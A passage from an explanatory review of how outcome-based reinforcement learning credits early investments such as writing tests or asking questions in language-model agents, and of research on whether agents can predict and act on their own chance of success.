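An accurate estimate is hard to get. A hopping robot looks much the same at step 300 as at step 100, so its critic has been trained on many similar states followed by further hopping. But a coding agent's context keeps growing, and if no training episode continues past the limit, its critic has no direct data on what happens next. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that the agent explores more of the task. For a coding agent, this could mean starting some episodes from half-finished work.

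### Training only on successes

Engineers can also discard every failure and train the agent to imitate its successful attempts. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analysed this method, which includes the rejection sampling discussed earlier. The new probability of action a in state x is the share of successful attempts in which the agent took that action there. By Bayes' rule,

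π_new(a | x) = P(a | x, success) = π(a | x) × Q(x, a) / V(x).

One round therefore multiplies each action's probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate, so failures still count.

In the earlier example of an obstacle after 100 steps, an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.98 succeeded 10.8% of the time with tests and 8.0% without them. If the agent initially writes tests in half of its attempts, one round of training raises that share to 57%. At a reliability of 0.999, where the success rates were 81.0% and 54.3%, the share rises to 60%. The two shares are close because most of the difference in reliability cancels out, as it did under the log objective.

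Success-only training also favours the better choice for the agent with the 60-step limit, which is to start immediately. That agent starts immediately in half of its attempts but in 63% of its successes, so imitating the successes makes an immediate start more likely. Dropping only the truncated attempts makes it less likely, because the update still penalises attempts that finish and fail. These make up 36% of the attempts that start immediately, compared with 8% of those with long preparation. Truncated attempts are much more common after long preparation, but the update doesn't penalise them. Success-only training treats both kinds of failure equally, because either kind leaves one fewer success to imitate.

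Russo proved that one exact round never lowers the success rate, but the improvement can be tiny. If two equally likely actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Brun and Sun (2026) showed in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly general conditions, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the agent tried at the start. An investment that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however useful it would be.

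These guarantees assume that the data contain enough successes to measure the shares accurately and that the agent collects new attempts after each round. The success rates in the formula come from the policy that produced the data, so if the agent becomes more reliable, its investments can't reflect that until it collects new attempts.

### When success was partly luck

Some methods use a fixed set of past attempts to train a model to predict the next action from the current state and the final result. To use the model, an operator specifies a good result, and the model predicts the next action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this can fail badly when results depend on chance.

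In their example, one action always earns 1. Another, a gamble, earns 1 half of the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the attempts that earned 1 came from the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, when the safe action would always have earned 1. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned correctly how often each action came before a reward of 1. Conditioning on that reward leaves out the attempts in which the gamble lost.

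This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which covers how often the agent succeeds, not how much it loses when it fails. Suppose instead that the gamble succeeds half of the time and scores 0 otherwise, while the safe action always succeeds. An agent that starts with an even mixture succeeds 75% of the time. After conditioning on success, it gambles a third of the time and succeeds 83% of the time, still less than the operator's request for success every time. If the agent made new attempts after each round of training, the share of gambles would fall from 33% to 20% and then to 11%. A model trained once on the original data would stay at 33%.

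Paster, McIlraith and Ba's solution, ESPER, groups attempts in a way that doesn't depend on luck. It then conditions on each group's average reward, which includes lost gambles. On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while ordinary conditioning earned about zero even with the best target.

A coding agent faces similar luck when servers, websites or users respond unpredictably. If its data contain only successes, they leave out the times when skipping a backup ruined the attempt and keep the times when it did no harm. The model can still learn that successful attempts more often included a backup. But it can't learn its own chance of success from such data, and a critic trained on them would predict 100% everywhere.

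### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Training can also hide failures by rewarding a group of attempts for its best result. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This rises with p, so the choice with the highest p is still best on any single problem with a 0/1 reward. But as p grows, further increases soon add little. With eight attempts, raising p from 5% to 6% increases the chance from 34% to 39%, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases it only from 99.6% to 99.9%.

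When the agent can stop and keep part of the reward, leaving out failures can change the best choice itself. In the earlier example, an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.98 and a single attempt should give up a guaranteed half of the reward only if it needs at most 34 more steps. Now suppose that all eight of an agent's attempts follow the same rule and only the best one counts, so failed attempts don't lower the reward if another succeeds. Continuing for n more steps is then better than stopping if 1 − (1 − 0.98^n)^8 > 0.5, which holds for up to 123 steps.

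This is the right attitude to risk if the harness will also make eight attempts and can identify the best one. An agent trained this way but given only one attempt would take far too many risks. The gap between the success rates for one attempt and for the best of many can be large. The agent in *AgentCPM-Explore* averaged 63.9% on the text-only tasks in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, but solved 97% of them at least once in 64 attempts. Its developers didn't train it on the best of 64, but doing so would have left little reward to gain on these tasks, even though more than a third of single attempts failed.

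## Does the training signal reach early investments in practice?

The training signal often doesn't reach early investments. Even if training counts every failure and credits each action correctly on average, an agent learns about an early investment only from attempts that include it. If the agent rarely tries the investment, or almost never succeeds afterwards, it may never learn to make it, even when it would be worthwhile.

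### What a group of attempts has to contain

GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so a group can teach the agent to invest only if at least one attempt invests and succeeds while another attempt at the same problem fails. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of each case. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. With groups of eight, an agent that solves a problem half of the time learns nothing from about 1% of its groups. That share rises to 66% at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and to 92% at 1%.

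Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, found that in preliminary runs on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 59% to 64% of groups had the same outcome on every attempt, which makes their group-relative advantages zero. A critic doesn't solve this problem. If every attempt at a task fails and the critic has learned to predict 0, the advantages are zero in PPO too.

Suppose the earlier agent, which faces an obstacle after 100 steps, writes tests in only 1% of its attempts. With a per-step reliability of 0.98, it succeeds in 10.8% of those attempts, so about one in 116 groups of eight attempts contains a success that began with tests. With a reliability of 0.999, about one group in 16 does. If the obstacle came after 50 steps, the less reliable agent would see such a success in about one group in 43. The distance to the obstacle cancels out of the decision whether to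 write tests, but it still affects how long the agent must train before it has seen enough successes that began with tests.

### Learning when to give up on a tool

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many such successes training needs. They used text puzzles in which the best decision is known exactly. The agent has to leave a room, but obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit. Each obstacle comes with two tools, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the familiar tool, the key, works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. For a share v of obstacles the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key looks the same in both cases. After k failures, the probability that the rule has changed is

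π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k).

With v = 5%, π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the agent has time for one more try, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The agent should therefore switch to the hammer once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, which here happens after two failures.

The experiment tests whether an outcome reward teaches the right response to a tool's known failure rate. It doesn't test whether an agent learns its own failure rate, although a jammed key and a mistake by the agent would lower the average reward in the same way.

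The small models, with 10.7 million parameters, learned from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player. That player switched tools with probability π(k), so the models learned to do the same. Before reinforcement learning, they put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. Training with GRPO and a 0/1 reward changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Both changes are improvements, because one failure is too little evidence for switching and two are enough. When the rule changed for 30% of obstacles, one failure was enough, and training raised the hammer's share after one failure from 67% to 84%. On new puzzles, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

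An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to weigh a risk of failure correctly rather than simply favour the action that usually wins. But it doesn't teach the model to report that risk. After two failures, the trained models gave the hammer a 77% probability when the chance that the rule had changed was 57%.

### When the right action is rare

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made early switching rare in the games the models learned from, by adding a second scripted player who kept using the key until it had failed four times. When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups still learned it. None of the 90 runs learned it when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, training reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key still won most games.

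Near the boundary, most runs learned to switch tools on either all nine of the puzzles' test rules or none of them. Each rule paired an obstacle with its familiar tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on no rules, 53 on all nine and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The models seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, which a success on any rule could reinforce.

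The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn the switch. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches at the right time and wins. If a single attempt at a given problem does this with probability q, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and summing this over all the groups in a run gives the expected number. Runs with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning the switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups and about nine in ten with 80.

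The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when the attempts were split into groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. A second win with the hammer adds little to a group that already has one. When the 400 problems from the runs with groups of 256 were each shown eight times instead of once, all 10 runs learned the switch, because every repetition creates a new group.

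The count also predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems did across different learning rates, optimisers, forms of GRPO and model sizes. However, dividing advantages by the group's spread raised the threshold by about half, and lower learning rates doubled or tripled it. The largest model had 85 million parameters and none of the runs used PPO, so the figure of 35 can't be applied directly to a coding agent.

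As an illustration, though, an agent that writes tests in 1% of its attempts would need about 4,100 groups of eight attempts to reach 35 successes with tests at a reliability of 0.98, and about 560 groups at 0.999. Both figures are probably too low, because a coding agent sometimes succeeds without tests, whereas only the hammer could remove a changed obstacle. The coding agent's successes are therefore weaker evidence of whether the tests helped.

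### Questions whose answers the agent can't use

An investment can also earn little credit because the agent is bad at using what it gains. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in tasks where the agent has to ask questions before it can give a good answer. The paper separates action selection (here, choosing informative questions) from belief tracking (updating one's view of the solution after each reply).

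In one task, the agent estimates a user's hidden preferences by asking the user to compare two items on selected attributes. A question counted as informative if each item was better on at least one of those attributes, since otherwise the user's choice would be obvious. Belief tracking was measured by how much closer the agent's estimate moved to the true preferences. In MediQ, a medical task with a simulated patient, the corresponding measures were the number of new clinical facts each question brought out and how far the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose relative to the strongest alternative. As agents trained with an outcome reward, their reward went up, but belief tracking improved only a little and the questions became no more informative.

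To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies fixed and replaced the agent's belief updates with those of a hand-written rule or a stronger model. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward. Many of the questions had been useful, but the agent had used the replies so poorly that the reward hardly reflected this.

Another test on MediQ replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". Accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.50% before reinforcement learning, and from 61.00% to 55.50% after it. The real replies therefore added about 11 points to accuracy before training but only 5.5 after it. Training raised accuracy by 25 points when the replies were blank and by about 20 when they were real, so the improvement came from the opening description of the case, not the conversation. The trained agent also stuck to its first judgement more often.

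They also proved a limit on how quickly an agent can leave this state. Let I be the informativeness of its questions and C its belief-tracking ability. Under their assumptions, when both are low, a small update of size η raises I by at most about ηαC and C by at most about η(βI + β′C), where α, β and β′ are constants that depend on the task. An agent that is poor at both therefore improves slowly at both. The theorem gives a minimum time to escape but doesn't show that escape is impossible.

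Their remedy, AReW, labels each question good or bad depending on whether it brought out new information. A fuller version also labels each belief update by whether confidence in the correct answer rose. Within each attempt, AReW adds to the advantages of steps with good labels and subtracts the same total from those with bad labels. It doesn't change the final reward. The table shows average test scores for two of the tasks.

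| Task and model | PPO | PPO with labels for questions | PPO with labels for questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Preference estimation, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| Hard troubleshooting, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Hard troubleshooting, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

On MediQ, the fuller version gained 10.8 points with Qwen and 7.3 with Llama. Labeling only the questions also improved belief tracking, which would be expected if a lack of useful replies had been limiting it. The same problem appeared under GRPO, so comparing several attempts didn't remove it.

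The size of the individual gains is less certain. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered the score from 80.3 to 40.0, but flipping 20% lowered it only to 65.0. With half of them flipped, the labels carried no information, yet the score was still 30.3, compared with 18.3 for plain PPO. Results probably vary a lot between training runs. The evidence for the remedy is therefore that it improved results in 27 of 28 comparisons across tasks.

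### A correct discount or a failure to learn?

If an agent can't use the answers to its questions, asking really is worth little to it. Suppose that consulting the owner of the online shop raises the coding agent's success rate from 40% to 80% if it uses the answers properly, which it does with probability u. Suppose also that asking carries a penalty worth 5 percentage points. If the agent asks in a fraction a of its attempts, its expected reward is

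J = 0.40 + a(0.40u − 0.05).

At u = 0.1, asking lowers the reward by 1 point, so the agent should stop asking. At u = 0.9, asking raises it by 31 points. But the agent can practise using the answers only in attempts where it asks, so the gradient for improving u is 0.40a. As training correctly reduces a, it also removes the practice that would raise u. The agent can end up with a reward of 0.40, when an agent that both asks and uses the answers would get 0.71.

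Every advantage in this example is correct for the agent as it is now. The discount for failure risk reflects the agent's present ability and leaves out what it could learn by making the investment, so training undervalues the investment for the agent it could become. The rare switch in the puzzles is a different kind of failure. Switching was worthwhile from the start, but the runs contained too few successes to learn from.

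*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described the link between ability and practice before language-model agents existed: "an incompetent agent will not generate much relevant training data". In the paper's simplest example, an on-policy learner that chooses the right action with probability p gets an update proportional to p(1 − p). A learner that is shown the right action gets an update proportional to 1 − p, which is a hundred times larger at p = 1%. When several skills also competed for the same parameters, on-policy training stalled on long plateaus, which disappeared when the training data no longer depended on the learner's performance.

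An agent that gathers little evidence may be correctly discounting for its own low chance of finishing, or it may have failed to learn. To tell which, we need to know whether it could already use the evidence it didn't gather. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on this from three models that explore games and simulated kitchens before answering. The untrained models gathered sufficient evidence in only 8%, 0.4% and 36% of episodes on the three benchmarks. Yet for every method tested, 66% to 92% of the answers given with sufficient evidence were correct.

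Training on the final outcome didn't close this gap, and average accuracy fell by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO. Rewarding agents at each step for continuing until they had sufficient evidence raised average accuracy by 17.1 points. At a given level of evidence, these agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones, so the improvement came from gathering more evidence. The untrained agents therefore can't have been right to stop early on the grounds that they couldn't use more evidence.

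Results are more mixed in simulated medical tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that depended on the final decision, and each question carried a penalty of 0.03. In a diagnostic task, outcome-only GRPO raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285, while the average number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8. An exact calculation put the best number at about 3.9, but that figure is for an agent that uses every answer perfectly.

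A weaker agent may do better with fewer questions. In a drug-dosing task, an agent trained with outcome-only GRPO asked an average of 1.40 questions and earned an average reward of −0.012. With extra credit for informative questions, the agent asked 2.67, close to the ideal agent's 2.77, but its average reward was lower, at −0.036. This suggests that asking fewer questions was partly the right choice for this model, though the comparison used only one training run for each method.

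### Larger budgets

The most direct remedy is more training, which worked in the puzzles. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count of successful groups. Splitting a fixed budget into restarts made learning the switch less likely. A single long run learned it for 9 of 10 random seeds, while eight shorter restarts learned it at least once for only 3 of 10.

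Larger models can also improve suddenly after a long time without progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found this pattern in models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on programming and simulation tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proved a version of it for training on tasks of mixed length. The model masters the short tasks first, and if tasks of the next length are much harder, its reward on them stays close to zero for a long time before rising rapidly.

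The amount of training needed grows quickly as the investment becomes rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimated that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times their original budget for even odds. If an investment currently lowers the agent's reward, like the questions at u = 0.1, more training only makes the agent invest less often.

### Denser credit

Another approach is to reward the investment itself, as AReW does, so that the agent can learn from a good question without finishing the task. But this also bypasses the failure-risk discount, because a good question can earn the same bonus whether or not the agent later ruins the attempt. The designer has to set the size of the bonus instead. In the drug-dosing task, Murphy and Saenz found that the model asked 1.24 questions when informative questions had a weight of 0.03, 2.67 at 0.1 and 4.10 at 0.2. At the largest weight,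 the average reward fell to −0.091.

Sin and colleagues include the agent's ability in the reward, which compares each action with that of a teacher program that computes the exact probability of each answer. The teacher also takes into account how accurate the agent's answers have been at similar levels of evidence. Where they have been unreliable, it assigns a lower value to answering and requests more evidence, so the agent's unreliability becomes a reason to invest more. The method needs a simulator that can compute the exact probabilities during training, which is rarely possible for a software project.

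Other methods look for differences between failed attempts. *SynAct* (2026) proves that if every attempt fails, scoring decisions by success gives them all the same score, while scoring them by how attempts end can still distinguish between them. The second kind of score shows that a decision affected the ending, but not that it improved it. FAULT, the method in *My FAULT*, has the agent diagnose its own errors and estimates from past outcomes how much each type of error matters. On ALFWorld, it got a usable signal from 95% of groups, compared with 41% for GRPO. Starting from the same model, agents trained with FAULT succeeded on 91.0% of new tasks, compared with 71.6% for GRPO.

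In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model had never solved. Failed attempts at the problems it would soon solve showed more uncertainty near the beginning. They used this early uncertainty to vary the penalties for failures, and the share of AIME 2024 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10 percentage points. But early uncertainty is only a rough guide to which failures came close, and it doesn't identify useful investments.

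### A better starting model

A model that already invests well and uses what it gains should start outside the trap. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix real software faults. With reinforcement learning alone, an agent based on Qwen3-8B scored 15.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of this skill. When it first imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, it scored 24.4%. Imitation helped the more capable Qwen3.5-9B much less: it scored 58.4% without imitation and 59.9% with it.

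Their method, SPLICE, directly estimates what an early step is worth to the agent. When all attempts at a problem fail, a stronger model picks a point in one of them and proposes three short sequences of actions. The agent then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each sequence. In one example, the agent succeeded once in three tries after a sequence that only diagnosed the fault, and all three times after one that contained the repair. Training gave these sequences weights of 12% and 88%. The diagnosis got less credit because this agent could seldom finish the task from there.

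With SPLICE, the agent went on to solve 18.9% of the training tasks it had failed at first, compared with 8.1% for plain GRPO. The weights helped, because the agent solved only 17.1% when every sequence that had led to a success counted equally. When the stronger model finished the attempts instead, so that the weights reflected its ability and not the agent's, the agent solved 19.4%. The difference between 18.9% and 19.4% is well within the variation between runs, so it made no measurable difference whose chance of finishing set the weights.

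Reinforcement learning can also reduce questioning that a model has already learned to do. In a task about renewing prescriptions, Murphy and Saenz first trained their model on examples of careful questioning, after which it asked 2.8 questions on average. Outcome-only GRPO then cut this to 1.3, while the average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431. On the seven high-risk cases, the average reward fell from 0.195 to 0.032, although seven cases from a single run are weak evidence.

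Much stronger models still have trouble gathering the information they need. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether models can draw up a workable plan when a person holds some of the facts. On a scale where lower is better, models scored between 0.03 and 0.26 when they had all the facts and between 0.60 and 0.98 when they had to ask for them. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model in the test, began with an unworkable plan in 58% of the tasks where it had to ask. The models had already been trained, so the comparison can't show whether outcome rewards caused the weakness or failed to remove it.

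## Do trained agents know their own chance of success, and do they act on it?

Language-model agents can partly predict their own chance of success, mainly by recognizing which tasks are hard for them. But they greatly overestimate how often they will succeed, and early in an attempt they can barely tell whether it is going wrong. They act on their estimates in some settings but not in others.

An agent's estimates of its own chance of success can be poorly calibrated, or they can fail to discriminate between successes and failures. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 70% of the attempts to which it gives a 70% chance, and so on for other percentages. Its estimates discriminate if they are higher for the attempts that succeed than for those that fail. An agent that succeeds half of the time and always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help it choose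 between tasks. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An agent can also have good estimates and ignore them when it makes decisions.

### Predictions before a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, then to attempt the tasks separately. The prompt warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The experiment switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a task before giving their estimate. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would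 solve. More capable models were generally no less overconfident and no better at telling which tasks they would solve, except in the Claude family, where both tended to improve.

In the second experiment, the models had to act on their predictions. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Earlier contracts, solutions and results stayed in the model's context, and the prompt included an instruction to learn from past failures. The tasks came from a pool of 271 that all the original models had solved and another of 193 that they had all failed. The experiment used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

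Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and roughly broke even. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most with experience, while some other models hardly learned from their failures. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

The models that earned more did so mostly by declining more contracts, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones barely improved. Declining more can raise earnings because an agent with mediocre ability makes little use of it when it accepts almost every contract. Suppose that the AUROC is 0.7 and that the agent's estimates for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. The agent earns about 6 cents per contract if it accepts the 90% with the highest estimates,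 and about 14 cents if it accepts only the top 50%.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions were rational given the models' own estimates. For each amount of money a model had already earned or lost, they looked for a single threshold that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, a rational agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

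p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is how much the agent values having w dollars. If p is 70%, losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which is why a small fall in their stated confidence could lead them to decline many more contracts.

Those high thresholds may also mean that the models partly corrected for their inflated estimates when they made decisions. If a model succeeds only 50% of the time when it states 70%, then declining everything below a stated 70% is the right policy for a risk-neutral agent. Each model also gave its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed the estimate because it was already written there. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent consults such an estimate when nobody asks for one.

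### Predictions during a task

An agent sees more evidence as it works, so its estimates of its chance of success should get better at separating attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. If it was well calibrated at the start, its average estimate over all tasks should stay the same, because rises on attempts that go well should cancel out falls on attempts that go badly.

In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten models worked on 499 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Every Claude Sonnet model's average estimate started too high and rose further during the tasks. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their ability to tell the two apart improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI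 models got better at telling them apart as they worked, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

Growing more confident with each step would make sense if agents noticed their fatal errors. In the earlier model of an unknown hazard, each step without a fatal error is evidence that the task is an easy one. But an agent that has misread the request may complete every later step smoothly, and then its apparent progress is no evidence that it is still on track.

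In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of each model, with the same abilities as the agent, read the agent's work and estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success rate | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished work |
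|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Here the estimates fell during the attempt, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates rose on SWE-bench Verified. But the drop was almost the same for attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail, and their averages stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. The observers seem to have become less confident simply because the work was unfinished. Their confidence returned when they saw the finished work, largely regardless of whether the work was correct.

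Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it. The AUROCs were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Later estimates may be worse because a plausible-looking solution distracts the observer from the difficulty of the task. In one case where the code failed, GPT's observer gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the name of a browser setting, then 82% after seeing code that looked sound.

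Asking the observer to look for bugs before it gave an estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect solutions by almost the same amount, so a simple numerical correction would have worked better. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for incorrect solutions and 5 for correct ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Those differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that some models have access to evidence of failure that they don't normally look for.

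### Decisions when mistakes cost more

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models become more cautious as the penalty for a mistake grows. The models could answer a question, gaining 1 point if right and losing λ points if wrong, or decline it and score 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% at λ = 1, 91% at λ = 10 and 99% at λ = 100.

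The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. Overconfidence explains only part of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, far below the required 91%. Yet when λ was 10 or more, only 19% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Applying the formula to those stated figures would have raised its penalty-adjusted score from −0.69 to almost zero. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

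This seems to contradict the contract experiment, in which the models' decisions fitted their estimates. But those contracts always had a penalty of 1, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested also acted consistently with their confidence when penalties were low. An overconfident model can do that easily, because at low penalties its own estimates nearly always favor answering. The models in the contract experiment also received feedback after every attempt and a strong reminder to decline when in doubt. So models can apply a threshold to their confidence, but they don't reliably move the threshold when the stakes change. An agent that weighs early investments would need to do both, since the chance of success that justifies an investment depends on the size of the investment.

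Agents that use tools also often act when they should abstain. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), 17 models made the right choice in 80.6% of cases where they should have acted, but in only 59.1% of cases where they should have abstained. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% and 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Models that were better at completing tasks were not much better at abstaining.

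The number a model states may also differ from whatever drives its decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that changed how often a model abstained by strengthening or weakening confidence signals in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models' decisions might fit such an internal estimate better than the stated one. Even so, an internal estimate is not guiding a model well if it leads the model to answer when the penalty for a mistake is 100 times the reward for a correct answer.

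### Training an agent to predict its own outcome

Ordinary outcome rewards pay the agent for finishing a task, whether or not it predicted that it would. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, added a reward for the prediction itself. At every step, the agent stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the attempt had ended, with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure, each of these statements earned

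1 − (c − Y)².

If an agent's true chance of success is p and it states a chance of c, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 20% chance would average a reward of 0.84 for saying 20% and 0.75 for saying 50%.

The method fits easily into GRPO. Even a group in which every attempt fails can improve the predictions, because attempts that stated lower confidence receive higher rewards. The update leaves out division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Bereket and Leskovec found could push predictions to the extremes.

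Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on the household tasks in ALFWorld with four versions of this reward. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but they accounted for only 5.7% of all steps because failed attempts were much longer. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had almost no calibration error.

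Training also made the agents better at predicting which attempts would succeed. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents recognised earlier which tasks they would fail, but they became no better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task.

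The result was more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The AUROC for attempts at the same game rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole episodes. The 0.27 rise is surprising because the agent has chosen an action by then but hasn't yet seen the result. That figure comes from a single training run, as do the ALFWorld figures for each version.

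The most informative result about ordinary training comes from a control agent in ALFWorld. It received the usual outcome reward and a small reward for stating its confidence in the right format, but none for the accuracy of that confidence. Its calibration error stayed at 0.43, which suggests that rewarding success doesn't automatically make an agent's stated confidence accurate. However, its success rate didn't improve either, so the training may have been too short or too weak to change much.

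The agents with accurate confidence succeeded 19% to 20% of the time, no more often than before. An agent can therefore learn to report its odds much more accurately without getting better at the task. The result doesn't show whether the agents would have used their estimates if doing so had helped them, because they had no opportunity to benefit from declining a task.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

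The difference between recognising hard tasks and recognising failing attempts affects much of the research on predicting failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90, without using any information from the attempts themselves. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.5.

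In standard tests, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC are between different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same agent at the same task, early predictions scored only 0.50 to 0.55, even when they used the model's activations. Predictions improved later in the attempt, and the outcomes of weaker agents were easier to predict.

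Before an agent makes an early investment, its best available guide is how often it fails on similar tasks, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Knowing that rate would be valuable because, as METR's data showed, agents always complete some tasks and always fail others. Later, the agent has to decide whether to check its work, start again or give up. Those decisions depend on whether this particular attempt has gone wrong, and early predictions of that are close to guesses.

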